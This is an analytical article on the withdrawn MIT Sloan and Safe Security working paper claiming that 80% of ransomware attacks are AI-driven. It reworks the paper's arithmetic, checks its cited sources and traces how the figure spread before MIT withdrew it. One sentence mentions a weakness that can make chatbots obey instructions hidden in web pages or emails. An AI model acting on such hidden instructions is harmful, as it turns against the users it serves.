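# The withdrawn MIT Sloan and Safe Security paper claiming that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI

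## Ransomware, AI and the evidence available in early 2025

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, is a working paper (research circulated before peer review) on criminals' use of artificial intelligence. Its subtitle gives 80% as the share of ransomware attacks that are "AI-Driven". Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), a research group at the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, issued the paper in April 2025. Two of its four authors belonged to CAMS, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. Security researchers criticized the 80% figure that autumn, and MIT took the paper down.

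Judging whether the 80% figure could be right requires knowing what a ransomware attack consists of and how much of it people outside the criminal group can see.

### How an attack works

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data, usually by encrypting it, so that criminals can demand money to unlock it. The word also refers to the crime, including cases where criminals only steal data and threaten to publish it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, and its National Crime Agency (NCA) described the ransomware trade in a 2023 white paper, *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*.

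A ransomware attack starts when someone gets into the victim's network. Often this is an access broker, a criminal who handles only this part of the attack. The broker buys stolen passwords in bulk or scans the internet for vulnerable machines, checks that the access works, looks up the company's size in business records and sells the access for thousands of dollars. The buyer then spreads through the network, often with tools that administrators and legitimate security testers also use, copies files, deletes local backups and runs the encryption program. Many victims notice nothing until then. A ransom note directs them to a negotiation page, and if they refuse to pay, the ransomware group may post their name and data on its leak site, a web page that lists its victims.

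The group named in a ransom note usually did not break into the victim's systems itself. Under the most common business model, ransomware as a service, the group writes the software and rents it to affiliates, who find a way in and carry out the attack. The group supplies a portal for building a customised copy, a chat system for negotiating and space on the leak site, and takes a cut of the ransom. When an affiliate of the LockBit group attacked Royal Mail, LockBit denied responsibility until it worked out which affiliate had done it. LockBit's own code has also leaked, and any criminal can now use it. The NCSC and NCA conclude that investigators often cannot attribute an incident to a single responsible actor. A group's name on an attack is therefore weak evidence about which tools the attacker used.

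Most of these break-ins don't take great skill. The two agencies blame the majority on poor upkeep, such as unpatched devices, weak passwords and the lack of a second login check. Criminals study a newly released patch to find the flaw it repairs, and a working exploit is usually on sale in their forums within a week. Many owners take longer than that to install the patch. About four months after Microsoft fixed one set of flaws in its Exchange mail servers, roughly 10% of the servers in one tracking exercise, or about 700 machines, were still vulnerable. Passwords are cheaper than exploits. People reuse them, malicious programs steal them from browsers, and marketplaces sell most of them for under $100. Brokers collect access wherever they can, then pick out the profitable victims.

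Sources differ considerably on how attackers most often get in. Quinn (2025) reported that stolen credentials were the most common starting point in the insurer Coalition's ransomware claims for 2024. The *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, ranked exploited flaws first for the same year, but it counted intrusions of every kind. In *Ransomware Under Pressure*, Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026) found that exploits were also the most common route in Mandiant's ransomware cases from 2025. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack, found that email was a more common route than either credentials or exploits.

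| Source | What it counts | Stolen credentials | Exploited flaws | Email and phishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinn, on Coalition | Ransomware insurance claims, 2024 | 47% | 29% | – |
| Mandiant | All intrusions with a known way in, 2024 | 16% | 33% | 14% |
| Sadayappan and colleagues | Ransomware investigations, 2025 | 21% | about a third | – |
| Sophos | Survey of ransomware victims, 2026 | 23% | 18% | 50% |

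Passwords and unpatched devices together account for between 40% and 75% of cases, depending on the source. The categories overlap, since an attacker may log in with a password obtained by phishing. The Sophos result is directly relevant to AI because text generators are most obviously useful for writing deceptive email. However, Sadayappan and colleagues saw ransomware operators make only limited use of deception in the cases they studied.

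### How incidents are counted

Nobody keeps a register of ransomware attacks. Many counts start from leak sites because anyone can read them, but Sadayappan and colleagues warn against relying on these sites alone. Groups typically post only the victims who refuse to negotiate or break off talks, so a company that pays promptly never appears. The count can therefore rise while the number of attacks stays flat. For example, if criminals hit 100 companies and 40 pay, the sites list 60. If they hit 100 the next year and only 20 pay, the sites list 80, a third more. Payment rates have been falling, which may account for part of the almost 50% increase in leak-site posts between 2024 and 2025.

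Other errors push the count up. Some groups invent victims, exaggerate, or repost old claims. Some posts concern only data theft. The group Cl0p had the third busiest site of 2025, but the vast majority of the incidents behind its posts involved no ransomware. The posts also vary in seriousness, so a newcomer such as FunkSec could top the table for two months largely through minor website break-ins.

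Police complaints have different gaps. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 for Cyber Insurers*, the FBI's complaint centre received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with direct losses of $32.3 million. The count leaves out victims who told nobody, and may leave out those who went to an FBI field office instead. The loss figure normally excludes lost business, wages and outside repair work, and some victims give no figure. Reported losses average about $9,000 a complaint, while the organisations in the Sophos survey, which are probably larger on average, reported a mean recovery cost of $1.7 million.

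Incident-response firms see the most evidence because their investigators can examine logs, malware and the intruder's tools, but only at organisations that hire them. They usually arrive late. In 49% of the ransomware cases in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report Executive Edition* (2025), the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers. Mandiant could not determine how the attackers got in for 34% of all the intrusions it investigated in 2024. Stolen passwords are especially hard to confirm as the cause, since the theft may have happened weeks earlier on somebody's home computer and the login looks normal. SANS, a security training organisation, thinks the true share of stolen credentials in Mandiant's 2025 cases is probably far above the recorded 10%.

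A trained investigator who cannot tell from the logs how an intruder got in will seldom be able to tell whether the intruder used a chatbot.

### Generative AI and ordinary automation

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, defines AI in its glossary as computer systems that perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence, and generative AI as the kind that produces new content such as text, images or video. Generative AI came into wide public use with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Machine learning is much older and is mostly used to sort things. A spam filter, for example, learns from labelled messages how to score new ones. Ordinary automation follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance and involves no learning.

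Malware has long been highly automated in this last sense. In 2017, WannaCry searched for other Windows machines with a particular flaw, copied itself onto them and repeated the process without a human operator. NotPetya also spread by itself that year. NCSC and NCA describe both as disruptive attacks posing as ransomware, because victims could not get a working key by paying. Siegel and colleagues call them "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". But self-copying is a fixed routine, which the Morris worm already used in 1988, and it does not by itself make a program AI.

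Code that changes its own appearance is also not proof that ransomware uses AI, because a much older technique gives the same result. Antivirus programs traditionally recognise malware by a signature, a telltale sequence of bytes. A polymorphic program evades this check by scrambling its contents with a new key each time it copies itself, which changes the bytes but not the behaviour. Virus writers were doing this by the early 1990s, and criminals today can pay a service to disguise their malware for them. Siegel and colleagues list polymorphism among the capabilities of AI-powered ransomware, and a language model can certainly rewrite code. The security company HYAS built a demonstration called BlackMamba in 2023 to show this.

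### What outsiders could know about criminals' use of AI

The text of a phishing email doesn't reliably show whether AI wrote it. Clumsy grammar used to give many phishing emails away, and NCSC pointed out that generative AI removes the translation and spelling mistakes. Fluent emails are harder to catch, but they aren't evidence of AI, because plenty of criminals write well or pay someone who does. Scripts are slightly better evidence, since unusually tidy comments can hint at a model, but the hint is seldom conclusive. Siegel and colleagues cite an April 2024 Bleeping Computer story with the tentative headline "Malicious PowerShell script pushing malware looks AI-written".

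The FBI's complaint data can't show how common AI is in ransomware either. Insurance Thought Leadership reported that only 16 of the FBI's ransomware complaints for 2025 carried a reference to AI. The FBI adds that label when the information it receives mentions AI, but a victim whose files are locked has no way of knowing what the attacker used weeks earlier. The same lack of information is a reason to be wary of any very high figure.

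Companies that run AI models are better placed because they can see what their users ask for. Microsoft published *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* in February 2024, and OpenAI published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* that October. Siegel and colleagues cite both. But a provider's records can at best link an account to a task, such as drafting a message or repairing a script. Linking the task to a particular ransomware victim also requires evidence from the victim's network, and the provider has no record of what a criminal does with a downloaded model on his own computer.

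The NCSC's assessment was the most direct official statement on ransomware among these early sources. The NCSC judged that ransomware actors were already using AI to make parts of their work more efficient, including reconnaissance, phishing and coding. Using probability terms with set meanings, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. It used a weaker term for ransomware, judging it "likely" that better access through AI would add to the global threat.

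The agency also broke the expected benefit down by type of attacker and stage of attack. It expected organised crime groups to gain in deception and data theft, and moderately in reconnaissance, but to see "minimal uplift" in writing malware and exploits and in moving through a network once inside. Novices stood to gain most in phishing, though from a low base. The more advanced uses would need good training data, expertise and money, and the agency thought them unlikely before 2025. TechRepublic's *UK Study* reported that Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary".

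This supports the fairly modest claim that in early 2025 some ransomware criminals used AI for some tasks, mostly in the early stages, and that it probably helped them. The assessment contains no count of attacks, no named ransomware group and no worked case. It also draws partly on classified intelligence, so readers must take its central judgement on trust. The working paper could not have used the figures Mandiant released that spring, because Kutscher (2025) announced them in *M-Trends 2025* on 23 April, 13 days after the date on the paper's cover.

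### Threat inflation

Political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011), then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, applied the idea to American cybersecurity policy and compared it with the case for invading Iraq in 2003. They accepted that the risks were real and pressing, but objected that officials and authors had predicted catastrophe on evidence the public could not check, and that much of the press had repeated the predictions.

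Brito and Watkins gave the example of officials who often warned that outsiders probed the Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day, a figure based on a loose definition. They answered that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see if it is locked, so the total is no evidence of an attack or a breach. They wanted the kind of evidence available for Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, whose code researchers had isolated and anyone competent could examine. Even then, they added, one proven case shows that a weapon is possible but not how probable its use is.

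They also thought that a "cyber-industrial complex" of contractors and officials had an interest in raising the alarm. This part of their argument is more contestable. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, agreed that the topic deserved debate but rejected their conclusions. Cramer and Thrall's definition of threat inflation includes the word "attempt", so the charge requires showing purpose, which is hard to prove. In a weaker sense, threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. That can happen through carelessness, and a reader can establish it just by comparing the claim with the evidence offered for it.

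## What the April 2025 paper claimed and how it reached 80%

Siegel and colleagues argue that AI has given attackers an advantage that defenders are failing to match. They describe criminals using AI to write convincing phishing emails, imitate an executive's voice and rework malware until antivirus programs miss it. Companies could use AI too, they say, but many lack the staff and money, face legal limits, or struggle with complex tools. Their stronger claims are that AI already automates entire attacks with little human help and that it is behind most ransomware.

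The paper's title describes 80% of ransomware attacks as "AI-Driven", and according to its executive summary, AI "drives" 80% of them in 2023 and 2024. The paper gives a calculation only for a narrower claim in its data chapter, that groups using AI were responsible for 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024. This claim differs from the other two because a criminal group can use AI to translate its ransom notes while people run all of its attacks.

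The paper ends with advice to defenders under three headings. "Automated security hygiene" means letting software find and patch weak points. "Autonomous and deceptive defense" covers systems that contain an intrusion automatically, keep changing a network's configuration, or feed the intruder false information. "Augmented oversight and reporting" gives managers automated risk estimates and simulations for testing a security strategy before adopting it. Some of this advice would be sensible whatever the true share of attacks that use AI. The paper states that a significant portion of attacks exploit unpatched software, misconfigured systems and compromised passwords, and a patch works equally well whether or not AI helped write the exploit.

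### Reworking the arithmetic

The paper does not list individual incidents, so nobody can check them. It has two tables of totals by group. The first covers the eight ransomware groups that the authors count as using AI. The second, several pages later, covers ten groups from 2023 to February 2025 and is the source of the figures below.

| Group | Events in 2023 | Events in 2024 | Among the eight "AI-enabled" groups |
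| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 344 | 340 | No |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No |
| Black Basta | 223 | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Yes |
| **All ten** | **2,751** | **2,811** | |

Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the 80.83%:

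- Eight groups in 2024: 815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272
- Adding Play and Medusa: 2,272 + 340 + 199 = 2,811
- Share: 2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%

Siegel and colleagues call 2,811 the total number of recorded ransomware events, but it is also the sum of these ten groups' attacks. It could be the total only if no other ransomware group had a recorded attack in 2024. The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of ten groups' attacks, not a share of all ransomware attacks.

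The choice of the ten groups makes the 80% figure even less reliable. The longer table's heading labels all ten "AI Associated", including Play and Medusa, but neither appears in the authors' separate list of 29 criminal and state-linked groups that use AI. If Play and Medusa use AI, the share is 100%, because the authors selected only groups that use AI. If they don't, the heading is wrong, and two groups represent every ransomware criminal who doesn't use AI.

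A proper calculation would divide the eight groups' 2,272 events by all ransomware events in 2024. Their share would be 65% if the total were 3,500, 50% if it were 4,544 and 41% if it were 5,500. A reader can use the total from any independent tracker, but trackers count differently and the paper gives no source for its own counts. Even then, the result would be the share of attacks by eight named groups, and it would measure attacks by AI users only if all eight used AI.

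The tables also contain smaller errors, most of which barely affect the result. ALPHV has 189 events in the eight-group table and 155 in the ten-group table, while Black Basta has the reverse. Somebody probably swapped the two numbers, which leaves the total unchanged. The paper also gives 2,811 as the count for "the 2023-2024 period", but that number covers only 2024. Over both years, the eight groups have 4,534 of 5,562 events, or 81.5%.

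The 2023 column lists 117 events for RansomHub, but the group only began in February 2024, according to *#StopRansomware* (2024), an advisory from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies add that RansomHub was formerly known as Cyclops and Knight, so the 117 may be attacks under those names, though Siegel and colleagues don't say so. FunkSec's 34 events in 2023 may also be too early, since the only source they cite on that group dates from 2025. If the counts come from leak sites, the years are uncertain anyway. CISA warns in *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory on LockBit, that stolen data may appear on these sites months after the attack.

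### The evidence that the eight groups used AI

The paper gives no test for deciding whether a group uses AI. The sentence introducing its list of 29 groups starts to explain why they qualified but breaks off before giving the reason. The column next to each name shows a type of attack, such as phishing or data theft, but not what the group used AI for. RansomHub's entry is just "Ransomware".

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups, raised this objection in a LinkedIn post. As he read the paper, a group counted if it used AI "for anything in any capacity", and the authors never explained how they had determined that a group used it. They did give a footnote for each of the eight groups, so readers can check the sources.

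The footnotes for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and Black Basta cite CISA advisories. These four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks that the paper links to AI, or three quarters. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, objected that CISA never mentioned AI in the cited reports, which is very nearly true.

The exception is a passage on page 22 of the LockBit advisory. In general advice about training staff, CISA and its partners note that systems such as ChatGPT make malicious emails harder to tell from legitimate ones, but they don't connect this to LockBit. They list nearly 40 freely available tools that LockBit's affiliates used, including a file compressor, several remote-desktop programs and the password extractor Mimikatz, and none is an AI model. The advisory also came out in June 2023, so it could not have documented LockBit's 815 attacks in 2024.

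The RansomHub advisory does not mention AI. RansomHub's affiliates got in through phishing, known flaws and password guessing, and they took exploit code from public websites. Before encrypting a computer, the ransomware typically uses ordinary automation to try to close 29 named programs, from Oracle's database to Notepad, so that it can lock the files they have open.

The FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), on ALPHV, doesn't mention AI either. It describes affiliates who called or texted employees, posing as their company's IT staff, to get their passwords. A cloned voice could help with this, but the agencies don't report one. Black Basta's affiliates used a similar trick, according to the FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024). They flooded an employee's inbox with spam, then called or sent a Microsoft Teams message, posing as technical support and offering to fix the problem. The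 agencies don't describe the group using AI.

Siegel and colleagues cited these documents as evidence that the four groups used AI, but the documents don't support that claim. The groups may still have used AI, since investigators would seldom be able to see it.

The remaining four groups account for 565 events, 314 of them Akira's. The source for Akira is a page on a site called AkiraDecryptor, whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". A forecast about 2025 is poor evidence that attacks in 2024 used AI. For Cactus, the paper cites a post by the security company Darktrace on how it detected and stopped the ransomware, and for DragonForce, a page by another security company, Halcyon, about an attack on a single firm. Neither title mentions AI use by the criminals.

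FunkSec is the best-supported case. A 2025 report on it by the security company Check Point has "powered by AI" in the title, although the title also includes the word "alleged". FunkSec had 74 events in 2024, out of the 2,811 counted. If the authors had included only FunkSec, the one group whose source is plainly about AI, their method would have given 2.6% instead of 80.83%.

### From a group to an attack

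The paper counts every attack by a group as using AI once it has classed the group as an AI user. Even in a well-documented case like FunkSec, this group-level attribution doesn't establish whether somebody used AI in a particular attack, or at which step. That would take attack-level evidence, and the two methods can give very different results.

Suppose there are only two ransomware groups, Red and Blue. In one year, Red's affiliates carry out 100 attacks and Blue's carry out 25. One Red affiliate, who carries out five of the attacks, writes his phishing emails with a chatbot, and investigators later find the drafts. In one of those five attacks, he also uses an AI agent that breaks in, moves through the network and encrypts the files without further instructions. Investigators find no sign of AI in any other attack.

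| Question | Attacks | Share of all 125 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the attack come from a group in which someone uses AI? | 100 | 80% |
| Is there evidence of AI in this particular attack? | 5 | 4% |
| Did AI run the attack? | 1 | 0.8% |

Each of the three percentages is correct for what it measures. The 4% is a minimum, since other affiliates may have used chatbots without leaving a trace. Most readers will take "AI-driven" to mean something like the last row, but the paper's method could at best produce the figure in the first row.

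Group-level attribution works especially badly for ransomware because affiliates of the same group use such different methods, as CISA and its partners observed of LockBit's affiliates. Affiliates also change groups. The FBI and CISA report that RansomHub attracted prominent affiliates from LockBit and ALPHV. If one of them had used a chatbot in attacks for both his old group and RansomHub, the paper's method would count every attack by both groups as using AI, including those by people who had never met him.

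Siegel and colleagues make a similar leap about phishing. They state that "AI-generated phishing emails" have increased by more than 1,000% since 2022, and cite a press release from the email security company SlashNext. The release's headline refers to a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, but the timing alone cannot show how many of them AI wrote.

### The paper's examples of AI-powered ransomware

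The paper gives several examples to support its claim that AI runs whole attacks, most of them old. Two are WannaCry and NotPetya. The paper uses the others, including Emotet, Ryuk, Maze, REvil, Conti and LockBit 3.0, to illustrate six supposed capabilities of AI-powered ransomware.

The paper's references show that most of these programs predate ChatGPT. They include a US government alert on Emotet from 2020 and analyses of Ryuk, Conti and REvil from 2021. CISA says LockBit 3.0 appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The references on Maze are undated. Today's chatbots are therefore unlikely to explain what the programs did, though the dates don't rule out older forms of machine learning.

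The behaviour itself doesn't point to machine learning either:

- Emotet guessed weak passwords and looked for misconfigured machines. Trying passwords from a list requires no AI, and here the authors themselves write only of "AI-like features". They use the same phrase for Ryuk, which Emotet helped to deliver.
- Maze regularly changed its code to avoid antivirus signatures, an old trick of polymorphic viruses.
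- REvil set its demands according to the victim's finances and industry. Access brokers look up the same kind of information in business records.
- Conti searched for backups and deleted them, and used Mimikatz to collect passwords. Black Basta's affiliates also used Mimikatz, and deleted backup copies with a utility that comes with Windows.
- LockBit 3.0, according to the authors, uses AI models to choose the best moment for encryption, often at night, on a weekend or during a holiday. A person with a calendar can do this. The CISA advisory describes fixed rules in the program, such as a check that stops it from infecting computers set to certain languages, and nothing resembling a model that makes decisions.

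Some of the newer examples do involve AI but come from laboratories. The authors present EyeSpy as a recent case of malware that plans and acts for itself, but it is a demonstration by HYAS, the company behind BlackMamba, and the title of the cited page describes it as a proof of concept. Near the end of the paper, the authors acknowledge that some functions they describe were "observed in controlled environments". Such demonstrations can't show how many criminals use a technique. The paper contains no ransomware case in which investigators found AI running the attack from start to finish.

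The critics emphasized the paper's old examples. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense, and he singled out Emotet as a threat that had not existed for years. Hutchins pointed out that several of the groups had died out before 2023, when the data begin, and that one was gone before the first GPT model came out. The old examples damage the paper's account of what AI-powered ransomware looks like, but they don't affect the 80.83%, because none of the defunct names is among the eight groups in the count. The only partial exception is LockBit 3.0, which is a version of LockBit's software, and LockBit was still active.

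Hutchins also wrote that he had personally tracked many of the groups in the paper and could testify that they did not use AI. His experience gives the claim some weight, and it is consistent with the advisories, which don't mention AI. But he didn't name the groups in the post, and an outsider would have difficulty ruling out that some affiliate had used a chatbot.

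## How the figure spread, was challenged and was withdrawn, May to November 2025

CAMS presented the 80% figure to its member companies, which pay for most of its research, on 21 May 2025, six weeks after the date on the paper's cover. Stuart Madnick, who directs the group with Siegel, told its members-only conference that "80% of ransomware attacks are now AI-driven", according to *AI and Cybersecurity*, CAMS's own summary of the event. The summary's writer introduced the claim with "Not surprisingly" and linked to the paper. The same day, Siegel moderated a panel that included Vidit Baxi, Safe Security's co-founder and a co-author of the paper.

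Madnick's wording matches the paper's title but is broader than the claim in its data chapter, that the recorded events "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". Most people who repeated the figure left out that qualification.

### How the wording hardened

Safe Security made the strongest version of the claim in *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity*, an undated page promoting the paper. The company wrote that AI was automating over 80% of ransomware operations, and described systems that pick targets, assess a victim's finances and write ransom messages with little human oversight. Siegel and colleagues claim that AI now automates whole attacks, but they never counted how many. The rest of the page advertises the company's software for managing cyber risk and ends with a link for booking a demonstration.

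Safe Security also wrote on the page that it had compiled the dataset behind the paper's incident counts and kept it in its Threat Center, a component of the software it sells. It did not name there the leak sites or reports the data came from.

In September, MIT Sloan's website carried the figure in an article by its editorial director, Zach Church. The article is now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, but its original headline was that 80% of ransomware attacks "now use artificial intelligence", according to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, Briefly's digest of reporting by The Register. MIT later rewrote the text, but Notaspampeanas had reposted the September version in *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*. In that version, Church wrote that the researchers had "examined" 2,800 attacks, which suggests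 that somebody looked for AI in each one, when they had only added up totals by group. Church named all four authors and their employers but quoted only Siegel by name.

Other outlets followed within days. Sivesind (2025) published *When Ransomware Meets AI* on 11 September in SecureWorld, which covers the security industry. He wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" because it rested on comprehensive, real-world data. He also wrote that criminals were deploying agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of steps themselves, to run campaigns from reconnaissance to extortion, whereas Siegel and colleagues had called such systems "emerging". Sivesind evidently copied the paper's eight-group table, because he gave its count of 189 attacks for ALPHV rather than the 155 in the paragraph just above the table.

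Çelebi's *MIT Sloan* (2025), a story for the technology site Dataconomy, repeated the figure the same day under a headline that credited only MIT Sloan. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* gave the remaining share instead. In the paper, that 20% consists only of attacks by the groups Play and Medusa. TechRadar also predicted a further rise in 2025 without giving a source.

Rosenquist (2025) linked directly to the paper's PDF in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, a blog post that Security Boulevard syndicated. He questioned none of the paper and didn't mention Safe Security. He described the paper's 2,811 events as cases "investigated" and added that criminals had adopted AI faster than the industry predicted.

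| Source | Wording of the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Siegel and colleagues, data chapter | Events "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" |
| Siegel and colleagues, title | Attacks that are "AI-Driven" |
| Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, on Madnick's talk | Attacks that are "now AI-driven" |
| Safe Security | AI "automating over 80% of ransomware operations" |
| Notaspampeanas, from Church's article | Attacks "powered by artificial intelligence" |
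| Sivesind | Attacks "powered by artificial intelligence" |
| TechRadar | Only 20% "not powered by AI" |
| Rosenquist | Criminals "used AI 80.8% of the time" |

The biggest change of meaning, between the first two rows, happened inside the paper. The journalists mostly repeated the claims in the title and MIT's article. But Sivesind, TechRadar and Rosenquist quoted no independent expert, and none of them told readers that the research had not been peer reviewed, although Sivesind did call it a working paper. They could have noticed the missing evidence without special knowledge by opening the advisory that the paper cites for LockBit.

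Beaumont reported that the Financial Times had also cited the figure, and the evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. Singh (2025), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic step up fight against rising AI cyber threats*, summarised a Financial Times story on 3 November about companies trying to fix a weakness that can make chatbots obey instructions hidden in a web page or email. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tackle Major AI Security Threat* credits the same newspaper. Rolfe, in *AI's security flaw exposes payments industry to new cyber threats*, covered the same companies and weakness for a payments trade site, and added that an MIT study had found that 80% of ransomware attacks in 2024 "leveraged AI tools".

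Rolfe's next number, a 60% rise in phishing and deepfake fraud, shows which study he meant, because Siegel and colleagues also give that figure, without a footnote. Rolfe doesn't credit the Financial Times, and Singh's summary refers only to unnamed studies linking AI to a rise in ransomware, but Rolfe most likely took the line from the newspaper's story. If so, the Financial Times printed the 80% figure at about the time MIT was withdrawing the paper.

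### Beaumont and Hutchins

Kevin Beaumont, a cyber incident responder who writes about security on his site DoublePulsar, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in a Mastodon thread that TechRadar later quoted. He objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI but gave no evidence. He said that he monitored many of these groups himself and that the claim was untrue.

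He explained his reasons in a longer piece on his site, which Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes. He argued that firms that investigate break-ins keep naming stolen credentials and flaws in unpatched devices at the edge of the network as the causes, and that more than three years of excitement about generative AI had not changed this. He concluded that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing".

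The data on break-ins count against the idea that AI runs most attacks, but they don't fully support Beaumont's conclusion, since a criminal who logs in with a stolen password may still use a chatbot afterwards. Beaumont also restated the 80% as a finding about generative AI, while Siegel and colleagues wrote about AI in general and included older programs. His complaint about missing evidence is much harder to answer, because it was up to Siegel and colleagues to support their claim.

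Beaumont called the paper an example of "cyberslop", a play on "slop", the common word for worthless AI-generated material. He used the term for baseless claims about AI-powered threats that trusted institutions publish for profit, relying on their reputation for expertise. Anyone can check whether a claim is baseless by following its footnotes, but showing that it was made for profit requires evidence of motive.

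Marcus Hutchins became widely known in 2017, when he stopped the spread of WannaCry by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. His LinkedIn post on the paper drew more attention to the criticism but probably played no part in the withdrawal, since he began it by saying that Beaumont had mocked the paper so hard that MIT appeared to have deleted it already.

He also complained more broadly that technology companies had for some time been disguising marketing as academic research, sometimes in respected journals. No journal had published this paper. The accusation that it was marketing rests on Safe Security's role in the paper.

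TechRadar and Techzine both reported that Google's AI-generated search summary had contradicted the 80% figure. This is weak evidence against the figure, because a model writes such summaries from web pages, which by then may have included the critics' own posts.

### Safe Security's ties to the researchers

The *Technical Advisory Board* page on Safe Security's website lists Siegel as one of ten members, under his MIT title. The page is undated, so it doesn't establish that he held the seat when he co-wrote the paper, and it gives no information about pay.

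Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's "board", which is misleading. They were referring to a technical advisory board, which gives advice but normally has no power to govern the company, as a board of directors does. Siegel, a principal research scientist, is the only adviser the company identifies with MIT. The list also includes a professor of cryptography, Debayan Gupta, but gives no university for him.

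Safe Security and MIT had worked together for at least two and a half years by the time of the paper. In a September 2022 press release, *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE's Board of Advisors* (2022), Safe Security advertised its product's algorithms as "co-developed with MIT", without naming a department or researcher.

Whether Safe Security paid MIT is less clear. Techzine wrote that the company was funding the collaboration, but this remains an allegation. CAMS relies on corporate money, and Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Join Us* says its research is "primarily funded by consortium members". Ordinary members pay $45,000 a year, or $35,000 if they commit to three years. Advisory members pay $120,000 a year for three years and can take part in research projects "of mutual interest". A jointly written paper would fit that arrangement, but the page doesn't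 list Safe Security as a member. Baxi's place on a panel at the members-only conference doesn't show that the company was a member either, since CAMS could have invited him as a co-author.

The company has a commercial interest in the claim, since customers who believe that AI drives most ransomware have a reason to buy its AI-powered software. On the promotional page, it says that AI-driven attacks are outpacing traditional defences and then adds, "That's where SAFE comes in."

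Siegel and colleagues also cite Safe Security's marketing as a source. They tell defenders that automated, AI-driven risk quantification helps companies evaluate new weaknesses and predict their effects, with a footnote to a Safe Security page entitled "How SAFE Is Transforming Cyber Risk Management for a Secure Digital Future". Safe Security sells roughly this service, and they cite no independent study showing that it works.

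The paper's cover identifies Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah as Safe Security staff, so readers could see that the company had helped write it. The paper discloses neither Siegel's advisory role nor any funding from the company. Those facts would have helped readers and journalists decide how carefully to check the figure. They don't show that Safe Security asked for a high number, and the critics produced no evidence that it did.

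### What MIT removed and what it kept

The PDF was still online in September, when Rosenquist linked to it. Hutchins wrote that the link had still worked the day before his post, and TechRadar reported the removal in November. MIT replaced the PDF with a notice that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Hutchins linked to a copy that the Internet Archive had saved on 8 July.

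MIT Sloan also changed Church's article, replacing the headline about 80% of attacks with the present one about three pillars for defence and cutting the sentence about the 2,800 attacks. In the new opening, experts at CAMS warn that criminals use AI "regularly" in cyberattacks, which is a far more defensible claim. According to an editor's note, MIT removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note omits the paper's title, the 80% figure and the reviewers' objections, so readers of the September version could not learn from it that the figure was in doubt.

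Parts of the paper stayed in the revised article without credit. In September, Church had quoted "the researchers" as writing that "AI-powered cybersecurity tools alone will not suffice". That sentence and the one after it come word for word from the paper. Church kept both but presented them as remarks by Siegel. The three pillars also come from the paper. Removing the references removed the names of the two Safe Security employees, so readers could no longer tell that a vendor had helped write the advice.

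Techzine called MIT's action a retraction, a term that usually refers to a more formal process. When a journal retracts an article, its editors normally publish a notice that gives the reasons and identifies who is retracting it. They keep the article available but clearly marked, and databases link it to the notice so that researchers who look it up see the warning. A working paper has no journal editor, and the institution that issued it can replace or remove it at any time without explaining why. Withdrawing a working paper is therefore not in itself a finding of error or misconduct.

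An institution can still choose to be more open. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT publicly explained why it wanted a different paper withdrawn, a former doctoral student's preprint on AI and scientific discovery. It cited the preprint's prominence in research discussions and the need to limit the effects of misconduct. Nobody has established misconduct in the ransomware paper, so MIT had less reason to make such a statement about it. But the ransomware paper was also prominent, largely because MIT had publicised it.

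### Siegel's reply

Siegel confirmed that he and his co-authors had received comments and were working on a new version as fast as they could. TechRadar quoted him as saying the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can take steps now to prepare. He neither defended nor retracted the 80% figure. TechRadar's writer took his remarks to mean that the paper "does not assert a definitive global percentage", but Siegel did not say that in the quoted remarks, and the paper's title contradicts it.

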